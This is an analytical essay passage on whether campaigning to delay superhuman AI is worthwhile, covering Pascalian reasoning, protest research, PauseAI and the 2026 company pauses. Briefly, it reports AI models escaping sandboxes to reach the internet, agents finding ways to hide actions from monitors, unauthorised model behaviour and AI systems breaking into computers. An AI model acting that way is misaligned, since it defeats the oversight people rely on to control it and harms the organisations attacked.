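Nobody can use past records to estimate the chance that campaigners will delay an intelligence explosion, as engineers do for engine failures, because no such records exist.

A commenter on the airline argument thought the real difference between sensible long shots and Pascal's mugging was how well supported the probability is. If astronomers had good data showing that a new telescope had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, people could accept the figure. The mugger's probability is suspect because Pascal more or less made it up, and it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The argument's writer agreed that people should greatly reduce the probability they assign to an outlandish claim, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, but thought they should then act on the reduced number.

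The discount is hard to choose. Suppose a campaigner thinks her chance of winning a year's delay is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 100 million or one in ten billion. The average is about one in three million, which gives an expected gain of about 2,800 years of life. Nearly all of that comes from the highest guess. If she rules that guess out, the average falls to about one in 200 million, and the expected gain to 41 years. With guesses this far apart, the expected value depends mostly on how much weight she gives the highest one.

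Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* goes further, arguing that people sometimes have good reason to round the probability of a very unlikely outcome down to zero, because evidence usually isn't precise enough to determine it. This seems right for the mugger, since Pascal has no way of telling a one in 10 quadrillion chance from one in 10 quintillion. It is less convincing for a campaign, because people can learn how often legislators change their minds or how close the last vote was.

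According to one participant in another discussion, some sceptics who call AI risk "Pascalian" object to passing laws based on personal beliefs that no track record supports, not to small probabilities. Raising the estimate from one in a million to one in a thousand wouldn't satisfy them, because both numbers could be made up.

### Reckless or timid?

A general rule against acting on very small probabilities would make these calculations unnecessary, but philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to state a good one.

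Fanaticism is the view that for any probability above zero, however tiny, and any certain benefit, there is some finite payoff so large that the chance of it is better than the certain benefit. In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research that has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. A fanatic would fund the research even if the chance were one in 10^100.

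Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson distrusts the reaction because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show how reasonable choices can lead to fanaticism. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. You accept. He then offers 100 years, with the chance of success again multiplied by 0.999, and so on. Each exchange gives you ten times as many years for a tiny extra risk. After about 13,800 exchanges,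 your ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of working. After 50,000, the chance is below one in 10^21, and you die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three possible responses. You can be reckless (their word for fanatical) and say that the last ticket is better than the first. You can be timid and say that at some point even a vastly larger reward doesn't make up for a slightly lower chance. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last isn't better than the first.

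Monton chooses a kind of timidity. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), he recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the payoff. This deals with both muggers, but it has problems of its own:

- Sometimes every outcome is improbable. In a lottery with a billion tickets and a billion different prizes, each prize falls below any sensible cut-off, but a person can't ignore all of them.
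- The answer depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. "Ten more years of happy life" may have a probability of one half, while each exact way of spending those years has almost none.
- A group can talk itself out of a good project. If two million campaigners each add one in four million to the chance of success, together they add 50%. With a cut-off of one in a million, each of them stays at home.

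Beckstead and Thomas fix the first two problems by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, but they think the resulting view is still implausibly timid. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any method of deciding which small chances to ignore will either give fanatical verdicts itself or make people's preferences circular.

Another way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how good things can get. Near the limit, even a huge benefit adds little, so a tiny chance of it is worth almost nothing. The drawback, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, is that choices here would then depend on distant events. If enough wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world would already be close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would hardly count as an improvement.

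I don't think the debate over fanaticism is settled. Following it would lead to terrible decisions in cases like Pascal's mugging, but the alternatives have strange implications in cases that look much simpler.

### Where the argument for delay falls

The argument for delay doesn't depend on resolving this dilemma. Fanaticism concerns payoffs that can grow without limit, and a campaigner who counts only living people can't keep raising the payoff as the mugger does. Even to a campaigner certain of disaster, a year's delay is worth at most 8.2 billion years of life.

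The payoff is limited, so some chances are too small to be worth taking. Suppose $2,000 would save a child who goes on to live another 60 years. Giving that money to a campaign instead does more good only if the donation has a better than 1 in 137 million chance of winning a year's delay. That threshold is close to Parfit's estimate of the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election, and about 70 million times larger than the chance for which Pascal gives up his wallet in Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging".

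The greater the sacrifice, the higher the chance of success needed to justify it. In one discussion, a participant was happy to vote but thought that spending a whole career on a chance of about 50 in a million would be Pascalian. Someone else replied that nobody would call it Pascalian to enter a lottery with the same 1 in 20,000 chance of winning if the prize was worth more than the ticket. The first participant is right that a career needs better odds than a vote. A person who could otherwise give $10,000 a year to the malaria charity for 40 years would save 200 children, or 12,000 years of life. To match that, a career in campaigning needs about a 1 in 700,000 chance of winning a year's delay. This test is demanding, but a person can fail it simply because another use of their time would do more good.

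Two additions can revive the mugger's argument. One is to count everyone who might live in the future. If that could be ten million billion people, a one in ten million billion chance of preventing extinction is worth as much as saving a life, and almost any action might reduce the risk of extinction by about that much. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses this idea to update Bostrom's dialogue. The new mugger asks Pascal to buy him a pint, and he relies on plausible facts about the long-term future instead of the magic in Bostrom's version.

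The other addition is very long life. If a good transition gave each living person a million years, saving everyone would be worth about 8 million billion years, and even a one-in-a-trillion chance of that would be worth about 8,000 years. Someone who campaigns for protective delay on these grounds relies on a speculative benefit as well as a small probability. Only postponing a near-certain disaster offers much less, but the benefit is less speculative because it is just more of the life people already have.

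If the required chance of success is 1 in 137 million, a campaigner doesn't have to know whether the true figure is one in a million or one in ten million, because both are high enough. But they do need some reason to think it isn't one in ten billion, and neither p(doom) nor the size of the payoff is such a reason. They can at least look at what earlier campaigns achieved, whereas Pascal had no way to learn about the Seventh Dimension, where his mugger claimed to work.

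## Does activism delay AI?

Nobody has measured whether campaigning changes when superhuman AI arrives. Researchers have measured how protests affect votes and opinions, and the best studies suggest that large, peaceful protests usually help the protesters' side. AI protests are far smaller than the ones in those studies, and they aim to change what companies and governments do, which is harder than winning votes. AI companies did slow some of their work in 2026, but they cited incidents, internal concerns and their own safety standards as the reasons.

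### What can rain show about protests?

Towns with large protests often vote the protesters' way afterwards, but this may be because the towns already agreed with them. Ideally, a researcher would cancel protests in randomly chosen towns and compare the results. Rain does something similar, because it keeps people at home, and a wet afternoon should have no other effect on an election a year later.

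Researchers therefore compare places where it rained unexpectedly on the day of a protest with places that stayed dry. (They use unexpected rain because places with wet climates may differ politically from dry ones.) They can then estimate the effect of one more protester:

votes per protester = (votes in dry places − votes in rainy places) / (protesters in dry places − protesters in rainy places)

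If rain kept 100 people away from a rally, and the party they supported then got 1,260 fewer votes in that area, each missing protester would have added an average of 12.6 votes.

That is about the figure for the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on April 15, 2009. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) found that places with good weather that day had a stronger local movement afterwards and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Rain reduced the Republican vote by about one for every hundred residents, and the share of people who strongly supported the Tea Party by 5.7 percentage points. Members of Congress voted more conservatively if their districts had seen large protests. The estimate of 12.6 votes per protester has a standard error of 4.2, so the true number could easily be six or 20. The rallies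 seem to have built local groups that went on campaigning until the election, so the estimate doesn't mean that each protester personally persuaded a dozen neighbours.

Neighbouring counties usually share the same weather, so the study's 2,758 counties provide less evidence than 2,758 separate experiments would. To check that this hadn't misled them, the researchers repeated the analysis with rainfall on 627 other days. Almost none of those days had as large an apparent effect. Rain on the day of the rallies also did not predict votes in 2008, before the rallies.

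An independent reviewer looked for other natural experiments of this kind and found five in total, all on nationwide protests in the United States. The reviewer had donated to a group that organises AI protests, and admitted hoping to find that protests work. Only the Tea Party study and one on the 2017 Women's March gave suitable figures for votes per protester. Together they suggest that if another 0.1% of the population protests, the side the protesters favour gains about 1.2 percentage points of the vote.

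There are only two studies, and journals may be less likely to publish research that finds no effect. To allow for this, for each real study the reviewer added an imaginary one with zero effect. The estimate fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. The reviewer still thought it about 90% likely that protests work in some circumstances.

The reviewer did not rely on a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, which had found a gain for the Democrats. Rain should predict votes only if it falls during the protests, but rain a month earlier predicted votes almost as well. As a check, the researchers tested nine periods in which rain should not have predicted votes, and found a statistically significant result in six. This might be because a wet spring often leads into a wet June, but some unknown difference between the counties could also be responsible.

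Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) followed the effects of a protest for much longer. They studied the first Earth Day, April 22, 1970, when people across America demonstrated for environmental protection. Places where it rained that day had less support for environmental spending in later surveys and more birth defects in the 1980s. Rain on other days predicted neither. This suggests that protests can affect people's health as well as their votes, but the researchers found little direct evidence of cleaner air or water. Of the five pollutants they checked, only carbon monoxide showed a clear change.

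### When protests backfire

Violence seems to reverse the effect. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) used rainfall as a natural experiment and found that violent protests in 1960s America reduced the Democrats' share of the white vote by about 5.6 percentage points. Peaceful civil rights protests appeared to help the Democrats, but Wasow had no natural experiment for those, so the places where they happened may already have been changing. When the reviewer pooled violent and peaceful protests, the average effect was no longer statistically significant.

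Peaceful protests can also backfire. *Protest and Incumbent Support* (Yeandle and Doyle, 2025) uses a survey that was already under way in Ghana when a three-day demonstration against the government began in September 2023. The protesters were complaining about the cost of living, poor public services and corruption. People who answered the survey just after the protest trusted and approved of the president more than people who answered just before it.

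The increase came from people who had voted for the ruling party. Yeandle and Doyle think these voters felt the protesters were attacking their side and rallied to defend it. Opposition voters already disliked the president, and the protest did not change their opinion. The ruling party still lost the next election in a landslide, so any benefit from the backlash was too small or too brief to save it.

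The Ghanaian protest targeted a president, whereas a march for an AI pause doesn't have to target any party. But the same thing could happen if voters came to see a pause as one political side's demand.

### How far is a vote from a delay?

In 2010, Tea Party supporters could vote for Republican candidates. Someone who starts to fear AI because of a march can vote for a pause only if a candidate supports one, and after that candidate is elected, several more steps remain before a law delays AI. We therefore can't convert the 12.6 votes per protester into days of delay.

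In a 2022 literature review, the research group Social Change Lab had medium confidence that protests can influence elections but low confidence that they can influence policy. It found mixed evidence on policy and very little on policymakers' beliefs. The change in how members of Congress voted after the Tea Party rallies is some of the better evidence that protests can affect legislation.

Protests have sometimes won delays. *Protests* (Cantoni, Kao and colleagues, 2024) mentions one protest that suspended plans for a polluting factory and another that delayed a nationalist school curriculum. One authority can usually grant delays like these, but delaying superhuman AI may require several companies and at least two governments to agree.

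It would also require lasting pressure. Cantoni and colleagues analysed 1.2 million protest events in 218 countries between 1980 and 2020. On average, the number of cities with protests fell by 40% in the week after a movement's peak. Even in many of the more persistent movements, the number a month after the peak was only about a fifth of what it had been. A company could wait out a few weeks of protest much more easily than it could outlast a permanent organisation that keeps meeting legislators.

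### How large is the AI movement?

PauseAI, which wants a treaty to halt the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI, is probably the best-known campaign of this kind. Two of its organisers, da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, say it has spent less than $600,000 since it began in 2023. In that time, it has established a presence in more than 15 countries and attracted thousands of supporters and volunteers. (PauseAI US is a separate organisation.)

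The British branch costs about £100,000 a year. In early 2026, around 20 volunteers each worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 people would reliably come to events. A year earlier, its largest protest had attracted fewer than 50 people. In February 2026 it helped organise a march of about 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies, and called it the largest protest ever solely about the risks of AI.

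PauseAI UK says its protests have doubled in size about every seven months. At that rate, a march in late November 2026 should have drawn around 730 people. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported "hundreds" at the march that month, which fits the trend but also much slower growth. The starting figure is uncertain too, because about half of the marchers in February came with Pull the Plug, a group more concerned with the harm AI already does.

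American protests have been of similar size or smaller. About two dozen people rallied outside the Dreamforce technology conference in September (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). In October, activists gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide protest for a freeze on rapid AI development (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026). About 150 people protested there on November 14 (zougla.gr, *Σαν Φρανσίσκο*, 2026). They wanted the American and Chinese presidents, who were about to meet, to negotiate a ban on superintelligence. The organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities worldwide.

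Many more people will sign a statement than attend a march. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the conservative strategist Steve Bannon. The signatures showed support across the political spectrum, but signing takes a minute and doesn't commit anyone to further action.

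In July 2026, AI company employees published a letter of their own, *Pacing the Frontier*. An employee's signature probably has more influence than a member of the public's, because a company can ignore outsiders more easily than the people it needs to build its models.

### What has lobbying achieved?

Campaigners also approach legislators directly. In August 2025, PauseAI UK published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, and more than 60 British politicians signed it. Google had not let the government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, it let the institute test Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but Google might have allowed the test anyway.

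In December 2025, the group helped arrange a parliamentary debate on AI safety and sent a memo to every MP. Its director believes three MPs used its notes in their speeches, and one of them later proposed an amendment the group had suggested. Other efforts reached fewer people. When the group showed a documentary in Parliament about a California AI bill, the audience included two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff.

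None of this has clearly delayed AI. One of the group's proposals would set up a channel for telling the AI Security Institute about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. This might make AI safer, but it would hardly affect when superhuman AI arrives.

da Rui and Fournes argue that lobbying needs a movement behind it. At their conference in Brussels, a member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with them but asked for more public support. They think policy experts can convince a politician that AI is dangerous, but that she will do nothing until acting is politically worthwhile. Letters from constituents can make it worthwhile even if they are badly written, because they show how many voters care.

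They say a pause needs a public mandate, agreement among experts and other elites, political will in several major powers, a treaty ready to use, and people able to exploit a sudden opportunity. PauseAI tries to supply the mandate, the political will and the readiness, while other organisations work on the rest. This account is plausible, but it requires a lot to go right besides PauseAI's own work.

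### Could PauseAI UK bring about a pause?

PauseAI UK has described two ways it might succeed. In one, 10,000 dedicated volunteers lobby every MP whenever Parliament discusses AI. Its director put the chance of recruiting that many before AI transforms society at about 20% with current funding and staff, or 50% with ten staff. Growing from 120 volunteers to 10,000 would take almost four years if the number doubled every seven months. That would be too late if AI replaces the best human AI researchers in 2027, as some forecasters expect.

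The director thinks recruitment will depend more on AI's capabilities than on how much time passes, because more people become worried as AI improves. If so, faster progress would bring volunteers sooner but leave them less time to act.

In the other scenario, a serious AI accident frightens the public, a million people march in Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a global pause. A critic who supports funding the group gave rough odds for this:

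- a 50% chance that protests keep doubling
- a 10% chance of a suitable accident
- a 10% chance that the government responds

These multiply to 0.5%. The critic pointed out that doubling alone would produce protests of only about 10,000 people by early 2029, so the accident would have to make them a hundred times larger. The same trend would produce a march of about 2,600 by the end of 2027.

The director replied that a government would be much more likely to respond after an accident, and put the chance of a suitable accident at about 30%. If the chance of a response after one were 50%, the total would be 7.5%. The two estimates differ by a factor of 15, mostly because of guesses about whether an accident would happen and how a government would react.

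Negotiations might open without producing a delay. Suppose they had a one in ten chance of delaying the transition by a year. The critic's estimate would then imply an expected delay of about 4.4 hours, and the higher estimate about 2.7 days. PauseAI UK could claim credit for only part of that, because if an accident frightened a million people, many of them would protest without its help. The critic also raised the possibility that Britain has too little influence over Washington and Beijing, which neither estimate accounts for.

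The summer of 2026 was a partial test of the second scenario. AI systems made by several companies broke into other organisations' computers, and the news coverage was extensive. Protests continued, but they attracted only hundreds of people. The organisers can fairly reply that nobody died and that they had been expecting something worse. Still, the public response suggests that it would take a much more frightening accident to bring a million people to Westminster.

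### Why did AI companies pause in 2026?

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found several ways out, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training on October 1. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

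The escape is enough to explain this pause, even if campaigners had no influence. The company stopped soon after the escape, worked on the security problem and restarted when it thought it had fixed the flaws. Around this time, outside evaluators at METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. This work for the company contributed to safety, but it was not a campaign to make the company stop.

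On September 28, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributed this to safety concerns among OpenAI's own researchers, and the company mentioned unauthorised behaviour by the model. Years of public argument about AI risk may have influenced these researchers, but there is no evidence that a protest or petition affected the decision. Holding back a release doesn't necessarily delay an intelligence explosion, because the company may still be able to use the model for its own research.

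Activism is more likely to have influenced Anthropic's delay, because no accident forced it. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety." He said no security incident had prompted the delay.

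Amodei also announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses any new frontier model to help build later ones. The wait is aimed at an intelligence explosion, since it briefly stops each new model from speeding up work on its successor. But he had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributed the shorter wait to pressure from competitors and investors, who want new models quickly. Anthropic had just raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public.

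It is unclear whether activists caused any of this. Ortutay notes that watchdogs had for years been asking the industry to slow down, and that pressure grew in 2026 after AI models appeared to evade human instructions. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out in July, and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. He may well have borrowed the phrase. That would suggest the letter influenced how he described a slowdown, but it wouldn't show that he delayed training because of it.

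Amodei also had other reasons to act. Researchers inside Anthropic were worried that AI might soon improve itself faster than people could control, and the company had long presented itself as unusually careful. If it would have waited six weeks anyway, campaigners did not cause the delay. Amodei still rejects a general pause.

It is more plausible that campaigners' years of arguing for slower development gave executives proposals to choose from when incidents made the danger harder to ignore. This is hard to test because the best evidence would be internal records showing that a company chose a longer delay because of employees, customers or legislators whom campaigners had influenced, and no such records are public.

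### How much delay did the pauses cause?

An 11-day pause in training doesn't necessarily delay superhuman AI by 11 days, and the effect of Anthropic's six-week pause is also uncertain. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects at Anthropic continued, and Amodei said they would recover some of the lost time. But the company also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. These moves may slow its progress for longer than the pause itself.

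Rivals can also keep working. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such short leads mean that waiting hurts Anthropic's competitive position, but they also limit how much the company can delay the transition unless others wait too.

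Even a small contribution to such a decision could be worth a lot. If campaigning made Anthropic's delay one percentage point more likely, and the delay moves the transition back by a week, campaigners gained an expected delay of about 100 minutes. Across the world's population, that adds up to 1.6 million years of ordinary life. Nobody knows whether the real contribution was one percentage point, ten or zero.

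Amodei does not want to rely on voluntary action and has called for laws that would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capabilities unless safety and security improve too. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could surpass humans. Campaigners may find it easier to win such laws now that two leading companies say they want limits, but they would still have to make sure the companies support the actual bills.

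### Did people who feared AI speed it up?

Some critics think the movement has been counterproductive. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that people who feared superintelligence persuaded others that it was possible and would be enormously powerful, which inspired ambitious people to try to build it.

He gives several examples. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to the Singularity Institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, another major supporter of work on AI risk, was an early investor in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, and within months they helped found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to start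 a rival, citing ideas about how to make AI safe.

The movement also encouraged talented people to work at these companies. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two of its leaders whether their warnings might accelerate AI. Both had heard the argument and accepted that it could happen, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the risk.

These examples show that worried people helped to found leading AI companies, but not how much later AI would have arrived without them. Thiel might have met DeepMind's founder elsewhere, and other companies might have hired the same researchers. If the movement brought a discovery forward by a month, it did much less harm than if it created an industry a decade early. Landau-Taylor doesn't estimate how much sooner AI arrived because of the movement, but his examples are strong enough that the movement should not assume its effect was small.

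Much of the early activity also differed from what PauseAI does now. Giving money to OpenAI or encouraging researchers to join it helps the company build AI, even if the aim is safety, while a petition for a ban gives a company neither money nor staff. The history is therefore a better argument against funding AI companies in the name of safety than against campaigning for them to stop.

Landau-Taylor thinks that if activists convince the American government that AI is enormously powerful, the government will develop it for military purposes, as it has every powerful new technology for a century. The same researchers would then do the same work in government laboratories.

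This is a serious risk, but his historical claim is too strong. Governments have sometimes restricted powerful technologies, as Grace's examples of human cloning and nuclear energy show. Nuclear technology is evidence for both sides, because the United States built the bomb first and restricted power stations later. By 2026, AI companies were already telling governments how powerful their products were, so governments didn't need PauseAI to tell them. Campaigners can reduce the risk by asking for limits that also apply to military projects, though those would be harder to enforce.

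Landau-Taylor also doubts that delay would help. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so they might be even less competent if the transition comes later. This objection is weaker if safety depends mostly on research rather than good government, because research can advance while institutions decline.

### Does PauseAI make pausing less likely?

In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, Eevee🔹 (2024) asked an online forum for objections to the group. One commenter thought its protests were juvenile and made everyone working on AI safety look foolish. The commenter first claimed that protesters called AI executives evil, but a video showed them chanting that companies "suck" and that executives were "reckless". Another participant found this tame for a protest. Plenty of successful movements have used ruder slogans, so the chants are weak evidence that the group does harm.

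The same commenter argued that other regulations, such as requiring safety tests or registration of models, would be better than a pause because they would slow companies down while also producing useful information. A supporter answered that such rules achieve little unless companies have to stop when a test reveals serious danger. Da Rui and Fournes say that a movement needs one clear demand, but that the supporters it recruits would help pass any serious safety law. If they are right, a campaign for a pause could be worthwhile even if it never wins one.

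Someone else accused PauseAI of copying the climate movement without having a similar scientific consensus behind it, and said its protests were like holding an Extinction Rebellion demonstration in the mid-19th century. Supporters thought the late 1980s were a fairer comparison, when climate scientists were beginning to warn politicians. One added that campaigners help create a consensus by acting as though the problem matters and challenging the industry's claims.

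The critic also expected the movement to ally with everyone who dislikes AI, including copyright lobbyists and opponents of automation. It might then use its influence to push for rules about image generators, which would do nothing to delay superintelligence. A participant pointed out that most of the public already wants AI to slow down, but another answered that this doesn't mean they want it because of the risk of extinction.

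The movement has since built some broad coalitions. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race among the partners for the October 2026 protest. These groups can reach far more people than PauseAI can alone, but several are associated with the American left. If voters see an AI freeze as a left-wing demand, Republicans may react as the ruling party's supporters did in Ghana.

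da Rui and Fournes accept that a movement can drift or become polarised, and say they designed PauseAI to prevent it. They keep its demands focused on catastrophic risk and refuse to work with groups that they expect to encourage violence. The British branch also avoids taking sides between parties. These are sensible precautions, given the evidence from Ghana and from 1960s America, but PauseAI can't control what other groups do in the name of stopping AI. If one of them turned violent, the public might not distinguish between the two.

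## Does expecting disaster strengthen or weaken the reason to act?

A person who is sure that superhuman AI will kill everyone has good reason to want it delayed, but may see no point in campaigning because they don't believe anyone can stop the companies building it. People call both beliefs "pessimism". Pessimism about the outcome is the belief that the transition will probably go badly, while pessimism about action is the belief that people can do little to change the outcome or its date.

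Expecting disaster makes pure postponement more valuable. Under the postponement formula, if a good transition brings 1,400 years of life, a day's delay is a loss when *p* is 50% but a gain of about 0.9 of a day for the average person when *p* is 99%. But doubting that campaigning can cause a delay makes every kind of effort less valuable, because a campaigner's expected contribution is the value of the delay multiplied by the chance of causing it.

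Pessimism about whether campaigning will work can have a much larger effect than pessimism about the outcome. Even if disaster is certain, a day's delay is worth at most one day to each living person, so someone who already thinks delay worthwhile gains little more reason to campaign by becoming gloomier about the outcome. But if they lower their estimate of the chance of success from one in a million to one in a billion, the value of campaigning falls by a factor of a thousand.

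It also matters why someone expects disaster. If they think the technical problem is too hard, that is no evidence that governments couldn't stop the work. But if they think companies will race ahead whatever anyone tells them, that race makes disaster likely and also makes campaigning difficult. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described such a race, saying that even developers who fear the technology are afraid to slow down because competitors could forge ahead. Each developer may be right that it can achieve little alone, but that doesn't show that a common limit would fail, and it gives them a reason to seek one.

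### What does effort add at long odds?

The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. Suppose that a treaty or a research breakthrough would double the odds, whatever they were before:

| Chance of survival before | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points | Expected lives saved |
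|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 | 820,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 80 million |
| 10% | 18% | 8 | 670 million |
| 50% | 67% | 17 | 1.4 billion |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | 390 million |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 41 million |

If *s* is the chance of survival beforehand, doubling the odds of survival raises that chance by *s*(1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*). The gain is largest when *s* is about 41%, so confident optimists and deep pessimists both have less to gain from improving the odds than people who think the outcome is close. But even when *s* is 1%, doubling the odds adds about one percentage point, which in a population of 8 billion is about 80 million lives in expectation. That benefit is enormous, so a 1% chance of survival doesn't justify ignoring work that really would double the odds.

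The assumption that effort multiplies the odds fits a world in which many things must all go right. If survival depends on seven things, each with a 50% chance, the overall chance is 0.8%, and guaranteeing one of them raises it only to 1.6%. Under other assumptions, expecting disaster strengthens the reason to act. If research removes a tenth of the risk, as in some of Bostrom's models, it adds five percentage points to the chance of survival when the risk is 50%, but 9.9 points when the risk is 99%.

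Pure postponement doesn't depend on any of this, because it gives people time without changing their odds. Suppose someone puts the chance of survival at 1%. If a good transition gives each person 60 more years, doubling the odds is worth about 4.8 billion years of life in total, while a year of pure postponement is worth about 8.2 billion. If the transition gives each person 1,400 more years, doubling the odds is worth about 113 billion and the postponement about 7.3 billion. A deep pessimist who doesn't expect AI to extend life greatly should therefore prefer a year's delay to a doubling of the odds.

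### Dying with dignity

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", which he presented as a new strategy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or even try very hard. People struggle to stay motivated when the chance of survival is so low that doubling it only takes it "from 0% to 0%", so he suggested that they aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

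The date made some readers wonder whether he was joking, but he gave dignity a precise definition, as the logarithm of the odds of survival. With logarithms to base 2, a project that doubles the odds adds one unit, or bit:

dignity = log₂(*s*/(1 − *s*))

On this scale, going from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 67%. Ten doublings of the odds would raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 50%. Yudkowsky acknowledged that enough doublings might mean nobody died, but told readers not to get their hopes up.

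The scale helps people who can only work on plans that are likely to succeed and who think no such plan exists. *MIRI’s Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* lists three options for them. They can change their psychology, which is hard. They can persuade themselves that something will probably work. Or they can do as Yudkowsky recommends and change their goal from survival to improving the odds of survival, which they can achieve even if everyone dies.

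But changing the scale does not change how many people a project can expect to save. Yudkowsky seems to have recognised this, since he wrote that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, and that he was now trying a little less hard. If a bit of dignity were worth the same whatever the chance of survival, he would have had no reason to ease off.

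Many readers disliked the idea. The most popular objection was that aiming for dignity felt like giving up, and that nobody would fight as hard for it as for a wonderful future. Another reader objected that results count, not effort, and that dignity won't matter once nobody is left to have any. Defenders answered that, by Yudkowsky's definition, anything that increases dignity also makes survival more likely.

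That answer is correct for a project with a known effect, but it can mislead people who are comparing gambles. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. A safe project would certainly raise it to 2%, which adds one bit. A campaign for a treaty has a 10% chance of raising it to 50%, which would add 6.6 bits, and otherwise achieves nothing. The campaign adds only about 0.7 bits on average, so someone who counts average dignity would choose the safe project. But the campaign gives an overall survival chance of 5.9%, almost three times the safe project's 2%. People can avoid this mistake by averaging the chances of survival before converting the result into bits.

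On Yudkowsky's dignity scale, the extra year that careful laboratories might gain by holding back is also worth nothing unless it changes the odds of survival, however much it matters to the people who live through it. One commenter who accepted that humanity was doomed compared the situation to hospice care and thought that delaying the end by a year would still be worth a lot. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) includes part of a mother's letter to her infant daughter. She couldn't promise the child a world that would last much longer, but hoped to give her a good childhood. For that family, a ten-year delay would matter a great deal even if it didn't change the odds.

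### Playing to win anyway

Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, offered a more cheerful frame. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. A player who is far behind gains nothing by losing more narrowly, so they should work out which cards could save them and play as though one will come.

Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a better name. "Dying with dignity" reminded him of terminally ill patients ending their lives, and a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure were sapping their motivation. But one reader said that "Death with Dignity" had finally convinced them to work on alignment. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that people respond differently to predictions of failure.

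People who plan around an unlikely chance of success may start to believe that it is likely. Yudkowsky warned against reasoning that if a plan can't work, everyone is dead anyway, so one may as well assume that it will. He thought people could get away with at most one such assumption, but that in practice they keep making more. If a plan relies on three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 1 in 1,000.

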